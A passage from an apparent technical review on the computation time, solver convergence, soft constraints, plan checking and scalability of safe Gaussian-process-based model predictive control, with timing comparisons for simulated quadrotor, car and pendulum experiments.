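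| Sampled functions (2024), simulated car | 4 | 16 steps | 45 points, 20 samples | EPYC 7543P, RTX 4090 | 32.2 ± 8.8 ms for one iteration, 63.9 ± 5.6 ms for two | 60 ms |
| Sampled functions with balls (2025), simulated pendulum | 2 | – | 36 points, 70 samples | EPYC 7543P, RTX 4090 | 104.6 ± 11.9 ms, one iteration | 15 ms |
| SageDynX, simulated car | 4 | 31 steps | 9 learned weights, 15 samples | i7-11800H, RTX A2000 | 32.0 ± 7.7 ms per control sequence | 60 ms |

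The quadrotor's 150 ms period leaves time for two iterations without online updates or one with them. Dubied and colleagues allowed up to 50 iterations, which could take 2.6 s without updates and 4.5 s with them. That delay was acceptable in simulation but would not be on a real quadrotor. Completing 50 iterations in 150 ms would require a computer 17 times as fast without updates and 30 times as fast with them.

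Of the 51.2 ms per iteration, evaluating the GP took 45.6 ms and solving the quadratic problem 5.5 ms, so a faster solver alone would help little. The software always evaluates a batch of fixed size and masks the unused places, so the evaluation takes just as long before the controller has collected enough data to fill the batch. The 5.5 minutes of offline computation do not count toward the 150 ms, and the contraction metric remains valid when the GP learns during the flight.

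The 2024 sampling method ran its overtaking test with two iterations per step, which took slightly longer on average than the 60 ms period, though one iteration fits. Prajapat and colleagues also timed one iteration with other numbers of samples: 21 ms with 5, 51 ms with 40 and 111 ms with 80. The graphics processor evaluates the samples in parallel, so the first few add little time, but on this hardware a single iteration reaches the 60 ms limit somewhere between 40 and 80 samples. The 2025 method was seven times too slow for its pendulum. SageDynX runs well within its time limit, partly because its car model has only nine unknown weights.

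A controller can miss deadlines even when its average computation time is short. In the cautious MPC experiment with miniature race cars, 99.8% of plans were ready within 20 ms. At 50 plans per second, that still leaves an average of one late plan every ten seconds, so the controller needs a fallback input. Long computations also mean that the controller acts on old measurements. If a plan takes 89 ms, the planner should start from the state it predicts for the moment the first input is applied, and allow for the prediction error.

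### Unfinished plans

The safety proofs require a plan to satisfy every constraint, but not to be optimal. The solver can therefore stop early without losing the safety guarantee if its current plan satisfies the constraints. With SQP, the current plan often does not, because the solver treats states and inputs as separate unknowns, so the predicted states may not follow the model until the solver has converged.

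For example, suppose the next state is u², its upper limit is 1.9, and the solver seeks the largest allowed input. Starting from u = 1, the linearised model predicts 1 + 2(u − 1), so the first iteration gives u = 1.45. The true next state is then 2.10, which exceeds the limit by 0.20. A second iteration reduces the violation to 0.005, and a third to a few millionths. Similarly, after one iteration in the zero-order example, the plan is at 0.8 with a margin of 0.52, and their sum exceeds the limit by 0.32.

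In the L4acados racing simulation, even a controller with the exact model sometimes crossed its own track limit, which Lahr and colleagues attribute to approximate convergence and delays in the simulator. They had set that limit inside the real track edge, and the car stayed within the edge. Prajapat and colleagues proved their 2025 method safe for a planner that solves its optimization problem, but they ran the pendulum with one iteration per step, so the successful run is evidence only for the one-iteration version.

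A solver that stops at a local optimum can also invalidate a performance guarantee. If it misses the true maximum of SageDynX's optimistic problem, the gap to the guaranteed reward looks smaller than it is and learning may end too early, although safety is not affected.

### Soft constraints

Dubied and colleagues used soft constraints, which let the solver exceed a limit at a penalty, so it always returns an answer. The excess is called the slack. If every slack is zero in the final plan, the guarantee holds. Otherwise the predicted set extends beyond the constraints, and the theorem does not cover that plan. Slack in the terminal constraint is especially dangerous because the plan may have no safe continuation.

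A squared penalty on slack causes small violations whenever a constraint limits the cost, even if some plan satisfies all the constraints. A sufficiently steep linear penalty causes violations only when no plan satisfies the hard constraints. For example, suppose the planner minimises (m − 2)² subject to m ≤ 1 + slack. With a penalty of 99 times the squared slack, the best slack is 0.01. With a penalty proportional to the slack itself, the best slack is exactly zero once the penalty's weight is at least 2.

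Slack is harmless in constraints that do not concern safety. Prajapat and colleagues add slack to SageDynX's requirement that a plan reach an informative state, but keep the safety constraints hard. A positive slack then means only that the controller has found no plan that reaches an informative state from its current one.

### Checking and logging each plan

A controller with a stored backup plan can check the solver's plan before using it. It predicts the states again from the planned inputs with the full model and accepts the plan only if all constraints hold without slack. Otherwise it continues with the backup plan. The check needs no derivatives, but each prediction step depends on the one before, so the computer cannot evaluate the whole horizon in one batch. On the quadrotor, two iterations without online updates would leave 48 ms for this check.

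The check does not show how often the controller had to fall back, so engineers should also log the following at every step:

- whether the solver converged, and the largest mismatch between its predicted states and the model
- the largest slack in any safety constraint
- whether the controller applied a new plan or the backup, and for how many steps in a row
- the computing time, including the slowest case.

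If the slack is positive in 3% of the applied plans, the run does not test the theorem, even if the system never left its limits. Frequent use of the backup plan reduces performance but does not make the system less safe.

SafeMPC is not recursively feasible, so it is normal for its solver to sometimes find no feasible plan. The contraction-tube controller is recursively feasible, so repeated failures suggest that the solver is stopping too early or that an assumption, such as the norm bound B, is wrong. Engineers can tell these causes apart by solving the recorded problems again offline with no time limit.

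### Higher state dimensions

Going from six state components to twelve multiplies the solver's work by about 64 if it treats the covariances as unknowns, and by about eight with zero-order optimisation. The contraction tube adds only one number per step at any dimension, although finding a contraction metric offline becomes harder as the dimension grows.

The computation a GP requires depends more on the unknown part of the dynamics than on the size of the state. The miniature race car had nine state components and three inputs, but its GPs predicted only three velocities from five quantities. The GPs did not need the car's position because the tyres behave the same everywhere on the track. A good prior model can therefore keep the learning problem small even for a large system.

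If the model error really depends on many quantities, the amount of data becomes the main obstacle. The 2024 car simulation covered three GP inputs with a grid of 3 × 3 × 5 = 45 points. A grid with only three points along each of eight inputs would have 6,561. With 6,561 points instead of 400, computing the triangular factor would take about 4,400 times as many operations, and computing each variance about 270 times as many. The number of functions that sampling methods need also grows steeply with the number of GP inputs.

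The full-size car, with ten state components, is the largest system in the timing table. It used the Gaussian recursion and has no proven safety guarantee. The largest system in the table that has such a guarantee in theory is the simulated quadrotor, with six state components.
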